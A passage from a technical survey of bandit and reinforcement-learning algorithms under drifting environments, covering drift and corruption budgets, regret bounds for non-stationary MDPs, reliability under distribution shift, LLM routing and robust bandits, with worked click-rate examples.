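Jia and colleagues were the first to reach the exponent 3/5, with an algorithm that restarts at regular intervals and does not estimate the slope. Its regret is of order K^(4/5) T^(3/5), or about 25,000 in this example. META reaches Suk's rate for every β without taking β or λ as inputs. Earlier methods needed both to bound the bias from old data. META's replays start at random times, and many fall in periods when that bias is small.

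The limit on λ, rather than smoothness itself, restricts the environment, because some infinitely smooth curve passes through any finite sequence of click rates. A site therefore needs evidence about λ before it can rely on one of the lower figures.

### Drift and corruption

Drift measures how far the environment moves from one round to the next, while corruption measures how far it is from a fixed environment. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018), each arm has a fixed reward distribution, but an adversary who knows the past rewards and choices can change the rewards, as a competitor might by paying for fake clicks. The corruption level C bounds the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward in each round. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) lets the adversary change the mean rewards instead,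 which makes C directly comparable with B.

Suppose ad A's click rate falls from 0.50 to 0.49 halfway through a million visitors and stays there. The drift is 0.01. Measured from the original rate, the corruption is 0.01 × 500,000 = 5,000. Choosing another fixed rate as the reference doesn't reduce it. At 0.495, for instance, each of the million visitors adds 0.005, which again totals 5,000. If there are ten million visitors and the rate still falls halfway through, the corruption is 50,000 and the drift is still 0.01.

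A brief change, by contrast, adds more to the drift than to the corruption. Raising one ad's mean by 0.5 for a single visitor adds 0.5 to the corruption but 1 to the drift, because the mean rises by 0.5 and then falls by 0.5. Drift is never more than twice the corruption, while corruption can be as large as B times T.

Regret bounds for corruption typically add a term proportional to C to the stationary regret. For linear bandits with d coordinates, *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) gives a bound of order d√T + √d C. Two separate ads form a linear model with d = 2. For the permanent fall of 0.01, this expression gives a regret of about 9,100 clicks for a million visitors and 77,000 for ten million, compared with 2,700 and 12,600 from the rate based on drift.

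The corruption model allows an adversary who reacts to the algorithm, whereas the drift bounds assume an oblivious environment, whose changes don't depend on the player's actions. In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019), the corruptions can depend on all the player's earlier actions, and the player need not know the total corruption C. The corruption model therefore suits a short burst of fake clicks, while the drift model suits a lasting change in users' tastes. *Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Heterogeneous Arm Classes* (2026) makes a similar distinction and counts persistent changes in the means, with a separate budget for each class of arms.

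### Does drift depend on how we describe the rewards?

Drift budgets and dynamic regret are both defined by mean rewards, which nobody observes. In *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023) object that the same rewards can have several valid descriptions. In their example, arm 1 has a mean reward of 0.8, and a fair coin toss sets arm 2's mean to 0 or 1 each round. Arm 2's rewards are then independent coin tosses, so we could equally say that its mean is fixed at 0.5, and no algorithm could tell the two descriptions apart.

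| Over a million rounds | Arm 2's mean is redrawn every round | Arm 2's mean is fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total drift | about 500,000 | 0 |
| Dynamic benchmark | 900,000 | 800,000 |
| Regret from always choosing arm 1 | 100,000 | 0 |

Always choosing arm 1 is the best possible policy, yet its regret grows linearly under the first description. The same objection applies to the earlier example in which a coin toss decided which of two ads had a click rate of 0.8 and which had 0.2. Both ads could equally be described as having a fixed click rate of 0.5, and under that description no algorithm has any regret.

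Liu and colleagues also consider a version that redraws arm 2's mean with probability q each round. As q approaches 1, the rewards become indistinguishable from those of a stationary bandit whose best policy earns 0.8 per round, but the dynamic benchmark stays at 0.9. They argue that aiming for such a benchmark leads to too much exploration. Several variants of Thompson sampling for changing environments choose arm 2 with probability at least q/2 every round, which loses about 0.15 per round when q is near 1.

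They propose to call a bandit stationary if the distribution of rewards from any sequence of actions doesn't depend on when the algorithm takes them. Both descriptions in the table are stationary by this definition. They also define regret relative to the reward achievable with a chosen set of information. If that information is the past rewards of all the arms, the benchmark in the coin-toss example is 0.8 per round, and always choosing arm 1 has no regret.

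Defenders of worst-case analysis can reasonably reply that an algorithm's reward doesn't depend on the description, and that the theorems apply to every description that fits. An algorithm that needs no budget, such as META, therefore has the best guarantee that any of those descriptions gives. In the example, the fixed description guarantees an expected reward within order √(KT) of 800,000, up to logarithmic factors. The other description gives no useful guarantee, but it doesn't weaken the first one.

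The reply is weaker when the hidden mean stays the same for many rounds at a time. With q = 0.1, arm 2's mean changes about 50,000 times in a million rounds. Its rewards come in runs, so no description with little drift fits them. The rate √(KLT) is about 316,000, which would guarantee a reward of only 584,000, compared with 800,000 from always choosing arm 1. A benchmark based on past rewards would be more informative here, but computing it requires a probability model of how the means change, which worst-case analysis is meant to avoid.

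### When good enough is enough

Many sites only need an ad whose click rate is above some threshold, not the best ad in every round. Herbert Simon called this goal satisficing in 1956. Satisficing regret adds up only the amounts by which the chosen ads' click rates fall short of the threshold. In a fixed environment where at least one ad is above the threshold, this regret can stay below a constant however long the site runs, because the site eventually settles on such an ad.

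Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, prove that a single change at an unknown time ends this. In their hard environment, one of two ads is Δ above the threshold and the other is Δ below, and they trade places at each change. With L segments, where L is at least 2, every algorithm's worst-case regret is at least of order

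L ln(Δ²T/L) / Δ.

If the site's operators knew when the changes would come, they could restart the algorithm at each one and keep regret of order L, independent of T.

The proof measures how much information the site must gather. The record of a completed run is enough to locate each change among n possible times with reasonable accuracy, which requires about ln n units of information. Each display provides at most 4Δ² units times the probability that the ad shown is below the threshold. The site must therefore show the wrong ad about ln n / (4Δ²) times per change, losing Δ each time. Because n grows almost in proportion to T, this loss per change grows roughly as ln T.

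Zhang and colleagues match this order with a simple algorithm. It tries the ads in turn until one ad's recent rewards show that it is above the threshold, and then keeps showing that ad. If the ad's average reward over some recent window falls clearly below the threshold, the algorithm discards the ad's data and starts searching again.

With a threshold of 0.4 and two ads whose click rates of 0.5 and 0.3 swap once, the lower bound is on the order of 170 clicks for a million visitors and 310 for a billion. The corresponding rates for dynamic regret are 2,000 and 63,000. So a little drift rules out a constant bound, but the loss it adds grows very slowly with the number of visitors. The algorithm's constants are larger. With its published confidence radius, it would need about 15,000 visitors to reject an ad that had dropped to 0.3, losing about 1,500 clicks. The bound also depends on the number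 of segments, so it guarantees nothing if click rates change slightly with every visitor.

Constant regret is possible again if one ad stays above the threshold throughout and no ad ever drops from above it to below it. An algorithm that Michel and colleagues designed for fixed environments then works unchanged. It shows the ad with the highest average if that average reaches the threshold, and otherwise picks an ad at random. Its regret doesn't depend on the horizon or the number of changes. Detecting improvements in neglected ads, which adds so much to dynamic regret, is unnecessary here because the site already has an ad that is good enough.

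## What changes when actions also affect future states?

The bandit theorems don't cover visitors who click on an ad less because the site has shown it to them too often. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, suggest handling this by counting the ad's recent displays and including the count in a state that the algorithm observes before it acts. The resulting model is a Markov decision process (MDP), and learning to act well in an unknown MDP is called reinforcement learning.

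An MDP has S states with K actions in each. In round t the algorithm observes the state s, picks an action a and receives a reward with mean rₜ(s, a). It then moves to state s′ with probability pₜ(s′ | s, a). A policy assigns an action to each state. A bandit is an MDP with a single state.

### Two drift budgets and two kinds of problem

Rewards and transition probabilities can both drift, and each has its own budget:

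Σₜ maxₛ,ₐ |rₜ₊₁(s, a) − rₜ(s, a)| ≤ Bᵣ

Σₜ maxₛ,ₐ Σₛ′ |pₜ₊₁(s′ | s, a) − pₜ(s′ | s, a)| ≤ Bₚ

If 0.1 of probability shifts from one next state to another, the shift counts as 0.2 toward Bₚ, because one probability falls by 0.1 and another rises by 0.1. Below, B is the sum of the two budgets. The drift must still be independent of the algorithm's choices. For example, showing an ad can move a visitor from "fresh" to "tired", but it can't change how tired visitors behave.

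In an episodic problem, the process restarts every H steps. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a retailer that sells a line of related products one after another. Each product is an episode, the stock level is the state and the order size is the action. The budgets measure change between the same step in successive episodes, so demand can change freely over a product's life without using up any of the budget. Regret is measured against the best policy for each product.

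In an unbroken run, the state is never reset. For example, a car company that auctions vehicles every day starts each auction with the unsold cars from earlier ones. The benchmark for round t is the best long-run average reward the company could earn if that round's rewards and transition probabilities lasted forever. A policy that anticipates changes could earn more than this benchmark. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) proves that the excess is at most of order √T when the budgets are fixed, which is less than the paper's regret bound.

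When runs are unbroken, travel times between states must also be limited, because an algorithm that can't get back to a state can't learn more about it. The diameter D is the average number of rounds the quickest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. Cheung and colleagues assume that D is at most some fixed limit in every round's MDP.

### Why transition drift is harder

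Suppose a shop makes each new customer an offer in the first of 100 steps. With probability 0.5, the customer subscribes and brings in a reward of 1 in each of the remaining 99 steps. Otherwise, the customer leaves. The offer's expected value is 49.5. If the probability of subscribing falls to 0.4, the expected value falls by 9.9 to 39.6, although this drift uses only 0.2 of the transition budget. A drift of 0.2 in the first step's reward would change the expected value by only 0.2.

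*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) proves that an action's value can change by at most Bᵣ plus half of Bₚ times the largest value available at a later step. The change in the shop example equals this limit, since half of 0.2 times 99 is 9.9.

Errors in the estimates also build up. Let Qₕ(s, a) be the total reward from step h to the end of the episode if the algorithm takes action a in state s and then acts optimally. It satisfies

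Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) × maxₐ′ Qₕ₊₁(s′, a′).

An algorithm estimates the value at each step from its estimates for the next step, so errors from all the later steps add up in the estimate for the first. Mao and colleagues show that if drift can change the true values by up to b, the optimistic estimate at the first step of an H-step episode can be too low by up to 2Hb.

### Travel times that exist only in the data

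In a run without resets, the best and worst states differ in value by at most order D, where D is the diameter of the environment, because the algorithm can reach the best state in about D rounds and loses at most 1 unit of reward in each. But a model fitted to drifting data can have a much larger diameter than any of the real environments that produced the data.

Cheung and colleagues prove this with an example that amounts to two rooms, each with a red and a green button. One colour takes the algorithm to the other room and the other colour does nothing. The working colour is the same in both rooms, but it changes every 1,000 rounds. At any moment the trip takes one round, so the true diameter is always 1. Now suppose the algorithm's policy happens to produce this sequence:

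| Rounds | Working colour | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | Green | Presses red in room 1 and stays there |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | Red | Presses red once and moves to room 2, then presses green and stays |
| 2,001 to 3,000 | Green | Presses red in room 2 and stays there |
| 3,001 to 4,000 | Red | Presses red once and moves to room 1, then presses green and stays |

In each room, red has worked once in 1,001 presses and green has never worked in 999. A model fitted to these 4,000 rounds implies that the trip takes about 1,001 rounds, although the total transition drift is only 6.

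Optimism helps less than one might expect. With the paper's confidence radius, a horizon of a million rounds and an error probability of 0.01, the most favourable model in the confidence set still has a travel time of about 3.5 rounds. If the window and the time between changes are both a hundred times longer, the travel time rises to about 35, because more data narrows the confidence set around a model that was never true. The regret analysis multiplies errors in the transition probabilities by the diameter of the algorithm's model, so a large diameter can ruin the bound.

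Earlier work on MDPs with a limited number of abrupt changes avoided this problem by assuming worst-case regret in every interval that contained a change. This approach fails under steady drift because every interval contains a change.

### Widening the confidence sets

Cheung and colleagues' remedy is to make the confidence set for transitions larger than the noise requires. Their algorithm works as follows:

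1. From the last w rounds, compute the average reward r̂(s, a) and the observed transition frequencies p̂(s′ | s, a) for every action in every state. Let n(s, a) be the number of observations.
2. Build the usual confidence intervals for the rewards. For the transitions, accept every set of probabilities p̃ that satisfies
 Σₛ′ |p̃(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)| ≤ 2√(2S ln(SKT/δ) / n(s, a)) + η,
 where δ is the error probability and η is the extra width.
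3. Among all the accepted models, find the one with the highest achievable long-run average reward, and follow its best policy.
4. Return to step 1 when the round number is a multiple of w, or when the algorithm has used some action in some state as often under this policy as in the w rounds before it.

The proof can use the true diameter whenever the widened set contains the true current transition probabilities. If it doesn't contain them, the transition probabilities must have drifted by more than η within the window, unless the noise was unusually large. Each such failure therefore uses up a substantial part of the budget, which limits how many there can be. With η = 0, a tiny drift could be enough to cause a failure. Widening doesn't repair the model in the two-room example, because the drift there is far larger than any reasonable η.

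Leaving out S, K, D, constants and logarithms, the main terms of the regret bound are

wB/η + Tη + T/√w.

The first term is the loss from failures. At most about B/η windows can contain that much drift, and the algorithm may lose the full reward for w rounds each time. The second term is the loss from exploring models that are too optimistic by η, and the third is the loss from noise. The terms are equal when w = √(T/B) and η = √(wB/T), which gives a regret of order B^(1/4) T^(3/4).

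For a million rounds and a budget of 1, the window is 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.03 and each term is about 31,600. A bandit with the same budget could use a window of 10,000 rounds and have a regret of order 10,000. With the other factors included and B at least 1, the rate is

D S^(2/3) √K B^(1/4) T^(3/4).

With ten states, two actions and a diameter of 5, this regret bound averages more than one per round until the horizon reaches about 1.2 million rounds, even ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

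The same rate holds if the budgets are unknown. A version of Bandit-over-Bandit chooses w and η, and learning these settings adds T^(3/4) regret, which is no larger than the regret already in the bound. The state at the start of a block depends on the algorithm's earlier actions, so the upper level uses Exp3.P, a version of Exp3 designed for environments that react to past choices.

In the extended version of their paper, Cheung and colleagues show that widening is unnecessary if, for every pair of states, a single action always has at least some fixed probability of leading from one to the other. Neither button in the two-room example satisfies this condition. Inventory control with a fixed cost per order satisfies it under a mild assumption about demand.

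Wei and Luo improve the rate for unbroken runs to B^(1/3) T^(2/3) by choosing η adaptively. Their base algorithm starts with little widening and doubles it when necessary, so a wide set adds to the regret only when the data are badly mixed. If the total widening grows too large, the algorithm treats this as a sign of change and restarts. Achieving this rate requires knowing either the drift budget or the largest diameter. If neither is known, the bound has an extra T^(3/4) term. The method runs inside MASTER, whose detection thresholds are too high to be reached at realistic horizons.

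### Episodic problems with a finite number of states

In an episodic problem no state can be worth more than H, so mixed data can't create an unlimited difference in value between states. Periodic restarts are then enough for a rate of T^(2/3). Mao and colleagues achieve it with RestartQ-UCB, which learns the values Qₕ(s, a) directly and never estimates transition probabilities:

1. Set every Qₕ(s, a) to H − h + 1, the most that the algorithm could earn from step h onwards.
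2. At each step, take the action with the highest value.
3. After enough new visits to a state and action at step h, compute the average reward plus the average estimated value of the next state plus a bonus for noise. If the result is below the current Qₕ(s, a), replace it.
4. After a fixed number of episodes, erase everything and return to step 1.

A refined version of the bonus gives a regret of order

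H (SKB)^(1/3) T^(2/3),

where T is the total number of steps over all episodes. With one state and one step per episode, this is the bandit rate. The algorithm needs the total budget, but not how much of it falls between two restarts. An extra bonus for that drift would raise all the values by the same amount, which wouldn't change which action looks best.

The lower bound has H^(2/3) where the upper bound has H. It uses the block construction with a new hard MDP in each block, changing only the transition probabilities. Transition drift alone is therefore enough to force regret of order T^(2/3). With ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode, a million steps and a budget of 1, the upper rate is about 271,000 and the lower rate is about 126,000. RestartQ-UCB would use about eight restart periods in this case. Mao and colleagues suspect that the lower bound is too low, because their construction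 doesn't let the transitions vary between the steps of an episode.

If the budget is unknown, their version of Bandit-over-Bandit adds a term of order H^(3/4) T^(3/4), or about 178,000 in this example. Wei and Luo's method avoids that term, but its bound grows with H^(5/3) instead of H.

Mao and colleagues also tested RestartQ-UCB on a "combination lock", a task that gives its main reward only after a long sequence of correct actions. When the environment changed abruptly, the algorithm earned 1.36 times as much reward as a version without restarts. It roughly matched a restarted algorithm for linear models while using 0.18% of the computing time, although the linear algorithm had no compact features to use.

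### Linear and mixture models

A table of values is impractical when there are many states. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair (s, a) has a known feature vector φ(s, a) with d coordinates. The mean reward is ⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩ and the probability of moving to s′ is ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩, where θ and μ are unknown and may drift. The value of every policy is then linear in the features, so an algorithm can estimate it by least squares. The path length P now adds up the changes in both θ and μ.

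Touati and Vincent give older episodes less weight in the least-squares fit and prove a regret bound of order d^(5/4) H^(5/4) P^(1/4) T^(3/4). The exponent of 3/4 arises for a different reason than in non-episodic problems. Least squares magnifies drift, as it does in linear bandits, and in an MDP the resulting bias also spreads from each step to the one before. Wei and Luo again achieve T^(2/3).

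A linear mixture MDP instead assumes that the true transition probabilities are a combination of d known models, such as simulators, with unknown weights. A fitted combination can produce invalid probabilities, such as negative ones. The multinomial logit mixture prevents this by exponentiating a score for each possible next state and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Wang and colleagues prove a rate of dH P^(1/4) T^(3/4) for linear mixtures, matching an earlier result for restarts. They also prove the first dynamic regret bound for logit mixtures, which is larger by a factor of 1/κ, where κ is small if the probabilities respond only weakly to the weights. For linear mixtures they cite a lower bound of order d^(5/6) H^(2/3) P^(1/3) T^(2/3). With ten coordinates, ten steps per episode, a million steps and a path length of 1, the upper rate is about 3.2 million, which is ten times the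 lower rate and more than the total reward available.

The table gives all rates in total steps, without constants, logarithms and the terms that remain when there is no drift.

| Setting | Drift measure | Order of regret | Required knowledge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken run, finite states | B | D S^(2/3) √K B^(1/4) T^(3/4) | No budget | Cheung and colleagues |
| Unbroken run, finite states | B | B^(1/3) T^(2/3), other factors omitted | B or the largest diameter | Wei and Luo |
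| Unbroken run, lower bound | B | (SKB)^(1/3) D^(2/3) T^(2/3) | Holds for any algorithm | Mao and colleagues |
| Episodic, finite states | B | H (SKB)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | B | Mao and colleagues |
| Episodic, finite states | B | H^(5/3) (SKB)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | No budget | Wei and Luo |
| Episodic, lower bound | B | H^(2/3) (SKB)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | Holds for any algorithm | Mao and colleagues |
| Episodic, linear | P | d^(5/4) H^(5/4) P^(1/4) T^(3/4) | No budget, if a second algorithm sets the discount | Touati and Vincent |
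| Episodic, linear | P | d^(4/3) H^(4/3) P^(1/3) T^(2/3) | No budget | Wei and Luo |
| Episodic, linear mixture | P | dH P^(1/4) T^(3/4) | P | Wang and colleagues |
| Episodic, logit mixture | P | dH P^(1/4) T^(3/4) / κ | P | Wang and colleagues |

### How hard is it to update a solution?

Regret bounds measure lost reward, not computing time. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) studies how much computation a small change requires, even if the algorithm knows the whole MDP and learns of every change immediately. Each change affects one action in one state at one step, and shifts probability from one next state to another. The algorithm only has to maintain an approximate value for the starting state.

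If the strong exponential time hypothesis is true, the average update provably takes, in the worst case, time almost proportional to SKH, the number of entries in a full table of values. With 1,000 states, ten actions and 100 steps, the table has a million entries, though each update changes only two probabilities. A much faster algorithm couldn't even reliably distinguish an optimal value of at least H/4 from one of at most H/100. The hypothesis is an unproved conjecture that, roughly, no algorithm for the general Boolean satisfiability problem is much faster than trying every assignment.

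The proof starts with two collections of n small sets. The problem is to tell whether some set in the second collection lies inside a set in the first, or whether every such pair barely overlaps. Under the conjecture, this takes about n² time. Papadimitriou and Peng turn each set in the first collection into a state that leads to the set's elements. An element leads to a reward if it belongs to the current set from the second collection, so the optimal value is high only when some overlap is large. Because the sets are small, replacing the current set takes only a few updates, and going through the whole second collection takes only slightly more than n updates. This solves the original problem, so the average update must take about n time. Further layers of states increase the difference between the high and low values.

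Adding a new action is much easier. The time per addition depends on H and the required accuracy, but not on the number of states. A new action can only raise the values of states, while a changed transition can raise or lower them.

Papadimitriou and Peng conclude that restarting may be preferable to updating. Their theorem supports saving up changes and occasionally recomputing the solution, but it doesn't justify discarding data. RestartQ-UCB discards its data when it recomputes, while the sliding-window algorithm of Cheung and colleagues recomputes its policy from recent observations that it keeps.

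Nonaka and colleagues found that keeping more information can greatly reduce regret. Their partial restart raises each learned value only by the maximum change the drift budgets allow. If a value has fallen to 5 in a 100-step episode and drift can have changed it by at most 2, the restart sets it to 7, where RestartQ-UCB could set it as high as 100. An adaptive version restarts only when recent rewards are so low that learning again should increase total reward over the remaining time. Their methods reduced regret by up to 74% in randomly generated MDPs and 91% in a combination lock, compared with RestartQ-UCB. They give no regret bound for these methods, and partial restarts require knowing the budgets and assuming that no learned value has fallen below the lowest true value since the last restart.

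## What do these bounds say about reliability under distribution shift?

A regret bound covers a fixed number of rounds, but many real systems run indefinitely while their environment keeps changing. Their operators care less about total regret than about how much they lose in a typical hour and in the worst hour.

### Average loss at a constant drift rate

If click rates keep drifting at a constant rate of v = B/T per visitor, the minimax regret amounts to an average loss, however long the site runs, of order

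(Kv)^(1/3).

With ten ads and v at one millionth, the tuned window from the earlier calculation gives a loss bound of about 0.04 clicks per visitor. Halving that bound requires drift eight times slower, and cutting it to a tenth requires drift a thousand times slower. Zhang's lower bound, with its constant included, implies that any algorithm loses at least about 0.0013 clicks per visitor in the worst case.

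More traffic reduces the loss per visitor. For a site with 100,000 visitors a day and a total drift of 0.1 a day, the drift per visitor, v, is one millionth. By this calculation, the site loses about 4,100 clicks a day, or 0.041 per visitor. With a million visitors a day and the same total drift, v would be a tenth as large and the loss per visitor would fall to about 0.019.

The exponent also determines how much the average loss falls when drift slows. For MDPs without resets, regret of order B^(1/4) T^(3/4) means that the average loss per step grows like v^(1/4), where v = B/T is the average drift per step, so drift must be sixteen times slower to halve the loss.

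These figures assume that the algorithm is given v. MASTER doesn't need v, but its guarantee is vacuous for fewer than about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds.

### Severe losses within a small average

A limit on total regret allows heavy losses just after a change. Suppose ad A has a click rate of 0.9, the other nine ads have 0.5, and ad A then drops abruptly to 0.1. The drop uses 0.8 of a budget of 1 for a million visitors. With a window of 13,600 visitors, ad A's observed click rate stays above 0.5 for about 6,800 visitors. If the site showed ad A to all of them (the confidence bonuses shorten the wait somewhat), it would lose 0.4 clicks per visitor, ten times the average of 0.04 that the bound allows. The total loss of about 2,700 clicks would still be less than 7% of the bound.

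An advertiser can absorb that. If the arms were medical treatments, thousands of consecutive patients could receive one that had stopped working.

One response is to require a minimum performance at all times. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline throughout. Suppose a site must always keep at least 90% of the revenue its default ad would bring. An untested ad might get no clicks at all, so at first the site can show untested ads to at most one visitor in ten. This constraint slows exploration, and Wu and colleagues find that the slowdown appears to be greater when rewards can change arbitrarily, at least for the algorithm they consider.

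*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) sets a stricter constraint: the expected reward in every round must reach a set fraction of the baseline's. It assumes a fixed parameter vector and a known baseline reward. Under drift, the default ad can get worse too, and evidence that another ad is safe goes out of date. If the site knows that an ad's click rate is at least 0.48 and the minimum is 0.45, steady downward drift of one millionth per visitor could make the ad unsafe after 30,000 visitors, and a sudden change could make it unsafe immediately.

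*Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026) allows both the rewards and the constraints to drift. Each action has a constraint value between −1 and 1, and a positive value is a violation. The algorithm steers away from violations using a penalty that rises after they occur and falls when there is room to spare. Regret is at most of order B^(1/3) T^(2/3), the same order as without constraints, and the constraint values add up to at most order √T. Over a million rounds, the bound on this sum is about 1,000, ignoring constants, or 0.001 per round.

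This limit applies only to the average over rounds. Room to spare in one round cancels a violation in another, so the total violation can be zero even if half of the rounds break the constraint badly. Si Salem also assumes that some mix of actions always satisfies the constraint with a margin. The stated rates require knowing how much the environment will drift, and the regret guarantee is weaker without that knowledge.

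*Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) achieves zero violations when constraints change slowly, but its regret guarantee is weaker because the analysis contains a term that grows in proportion to T.

### When exploration is expensive

In the tuned-window calculation, two thirds of the 0.04 loss comes from noise, mostly because the site has to keep showing inferior ads to measure them. The theorems count this loss like any other. They scale every loss to between 0 and 1 and add the losses up, so an accident in one round counts no more than a missed click. The theorems for MDPs without resets also assume that the algorithm can get from any state to any other, which is false if an action does permanent damage.

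Some systems can test alternatives without exposing users to them. Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, consider a service that sends each request to one of several language models. For a random fraction ρ of requests, the service also runs the other approved models and scores their answers. They call this a shadow audit. If s features of a request determine each model's quality, and leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, a window of w requests gives a regret of order

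T√(s/(ρw)) + wB,

where B includes changes in the models' use of resources as well as in their quality. With the best window, the regret due to drift is of order (sB/ρ)^(1/3) T^(2/3). Cutting the audit rate to an eighth therefore doubles it.

In simulations with 4,800 requests, four models and two shifts in quality, the router kept 97% to 98% of the value obtained by a router that knew each model's true current quality. It audited 28% of requests, and running three extra models on each of those adds about 84% to the number of model calls. The data were synthetic, so the result doesn't show how the method would handle real changes in quality.

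### Missing and incorrect rewards

The bounds also assume that a reward arrives after every choice and measures what the operator cares about. If a language model grades the answers and becomes more lenient towards long ones, a router can have low regret by the grader's scores while users get worse answers. The corruption bounds discussed earlier cover only a limited total of false rewards, and a lasting measurement error adds to that total in every round.

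Checking more rewards by hand reduces the problem, but each check takes work. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) studies routing when the algorithm can observe only a limited number of rewards. Observing every reward gave the lowest regret on two sets of graded prompts. But the comparison uses static regret, so it doesn't measure how well a router with few rewards tracks drift.

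### Drift that leaves no trace

A site can use its own data to show that click rates drifted by at least some amount, but not to confirm that the total stayed within the drift budget. Suppose ad B's click rate rises from 0.3 to 0.9 for 500 visitors, none of whom are shown the ad, and then returns to 0.3. This adds 1.2 to the total drift but leaves no evidence in the site's data.

Routine tests narrow this gap. To notice when an ad moves from 0.2 behind the leader to 0.2 ahead for 1,000 visitors, the site needs to show it about 25 times in that period, ignoring constants. With nine neglected ads, that is 225 tests per 1,000 visitors. While nothing changes, these tests lose 45 clicks, or 0.045 per visitor, slightly more than the entire average loss in the tuned-window calculation.

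When the arms are language models from outside providers, an operator can sometimes detect a change without waiting for rewards. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that sends a very short prompt and records the probabilities the model assigns to the next token. The study checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. At one provider, Fireworks, it found nine changes across 14 endpoints, or about 2.2 per endpoint per year. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. The method can show that a model has changed, but not whether its answers are better or worse.

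*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies run their own tests on each update and block it until someone has reviewed any failures. The testing and review take work and delay updates. Blocking an update also requires access to the old version, which a company may not have if the provider has replaced it without notice.

### Robust bandits: a guarantee that survives endless change

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) takes a different approach, in which the algorithm doesn't try to follow every change. Each arm has a set of possible outcome distributions, called a credal set, and in each round the environment can use any distribution in the chosen arm's set. The environment can keep changing the distribution forever and can react to what the algorithm has done. Later papers call this a robust bandit.

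The algorithm doesn't know the sets, but it knows a class of hypotheses that contains the correct one. An arm's guaranteed value is its expected reward under the worst distribution in its set. If V* is the highest guaranteed value of any arm, then

Robust regret = T × V* − expected total reward.

Suppose ad A's click rate can vary between 0.4 and 0.8 and ad B's between 0.3 and 0.9. The guaranteed values are 0.4 and 0.3, so V* is 0.4. Before each visitor, a fair coin toss sets the rates to either 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B, or 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B. Each ad averages 0.6 clicks per visitor, so the expected total from a million visitors is 600,000 clicks under any algorithm.

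| Benchmark | Clicks under the benchmark | Regret of every algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Best ad for each visitor (dynamic) | 850,000 | 250,000 |
| Guaranteed value (robust) | 400,000 | −200,000 |

The total drift is about 300,000, so the drift bounds guarantee nothing here. The robust guarantee still holds, but it ensures only about 400,000 clicks. Kosoy calls this a weaker notion of regret.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that existing algorithms are enough when the number of arms is finite. Always showing ad A earns at least 0.4 clicks per visitor whatever the environment does, and Exp3 comes within order √(KT) clicks of the best single ad. For two ads and a million visitors, the Exp3 bound used earlier is about 3,100 clicks, so the site can expect at least about 397,000.

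The new theory matters when there are infinitely many actions. In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed but unknown average number of trips to the beach and the cinema combined, but the split between the two varies unpredictably and may depend on the lights. An algorithm can learn the combined average without learning to predict the split, and then choose timings that keep waiting times low even under the worst split. Its regret relative to the value guaranteed under the worst split is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

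Kosoy and Pathak give an algorithm that achieves this order in polynomial time for a class of linear problems:

1. Keep a set of average outcomes that the algorithm currently considers possible for each action. The set starts small, which makes the worst case look better than it may be.
2. Choose the action with the best worst case, counting outcomes outside the set but with a penalty that grows with their distance from it.
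3. Repeat that action until the average outcome is clearly outside the set.
4. Enlarge the set to include the new outcome, and return to step 2.

While the average outcome stays close to the set, the action earns nearly V* or more. When an outcome falls far outside the set, the algorithm learns something lasting about what the environment can do, and this can happen only about log T times. With a penalty of weight λ, the regret is of order λ log T + T/λ, and setting λ to √T gives the result. The algorithm never has to learn about outcomes that the environment doesn't produce.

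*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to episodic MDPs. With S states, K actions and H steps per episode, regret over T episodes is of order H√(S³KT), up to logarithmic factors, though they have no efficient algorithm that achieves this. They also note that low regret on every hypothesis lets the algorithm benefit from a mild environment. If ad A's click rate never falls below 0.55, and the class contains a hypothesis with that lower bound, the guarantee rises to about 550,000 clicks.

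The credal sets must stay fixed, so this approach limits where the environment can go rather than how much it drifts in total. Wider sets make that limit more believable but lower the guaranteed value. If every click rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1, V* would be zero. The efficient algorithm is also hard to extend, since Kosoy and Pathak prove that several small generalisations of their linear problem are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them unless P = NP.

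Kosoy and Pathak connect this work to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They regard alignment as largely a learning problem, in which an AI has only partial information about its users and the world. Standard theory often assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the environment exactly, which is implausible when the environment contains other agents as complex as the learner. Kosoy and Pathak cite the view that efficient learning without this assumption is crucial to solving alignment, and call their result a small step in that direction. However, their algorithm is given the reward function, so the theorem doesn't address how an AI would learn what its users want.

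### What drift looks like in real data

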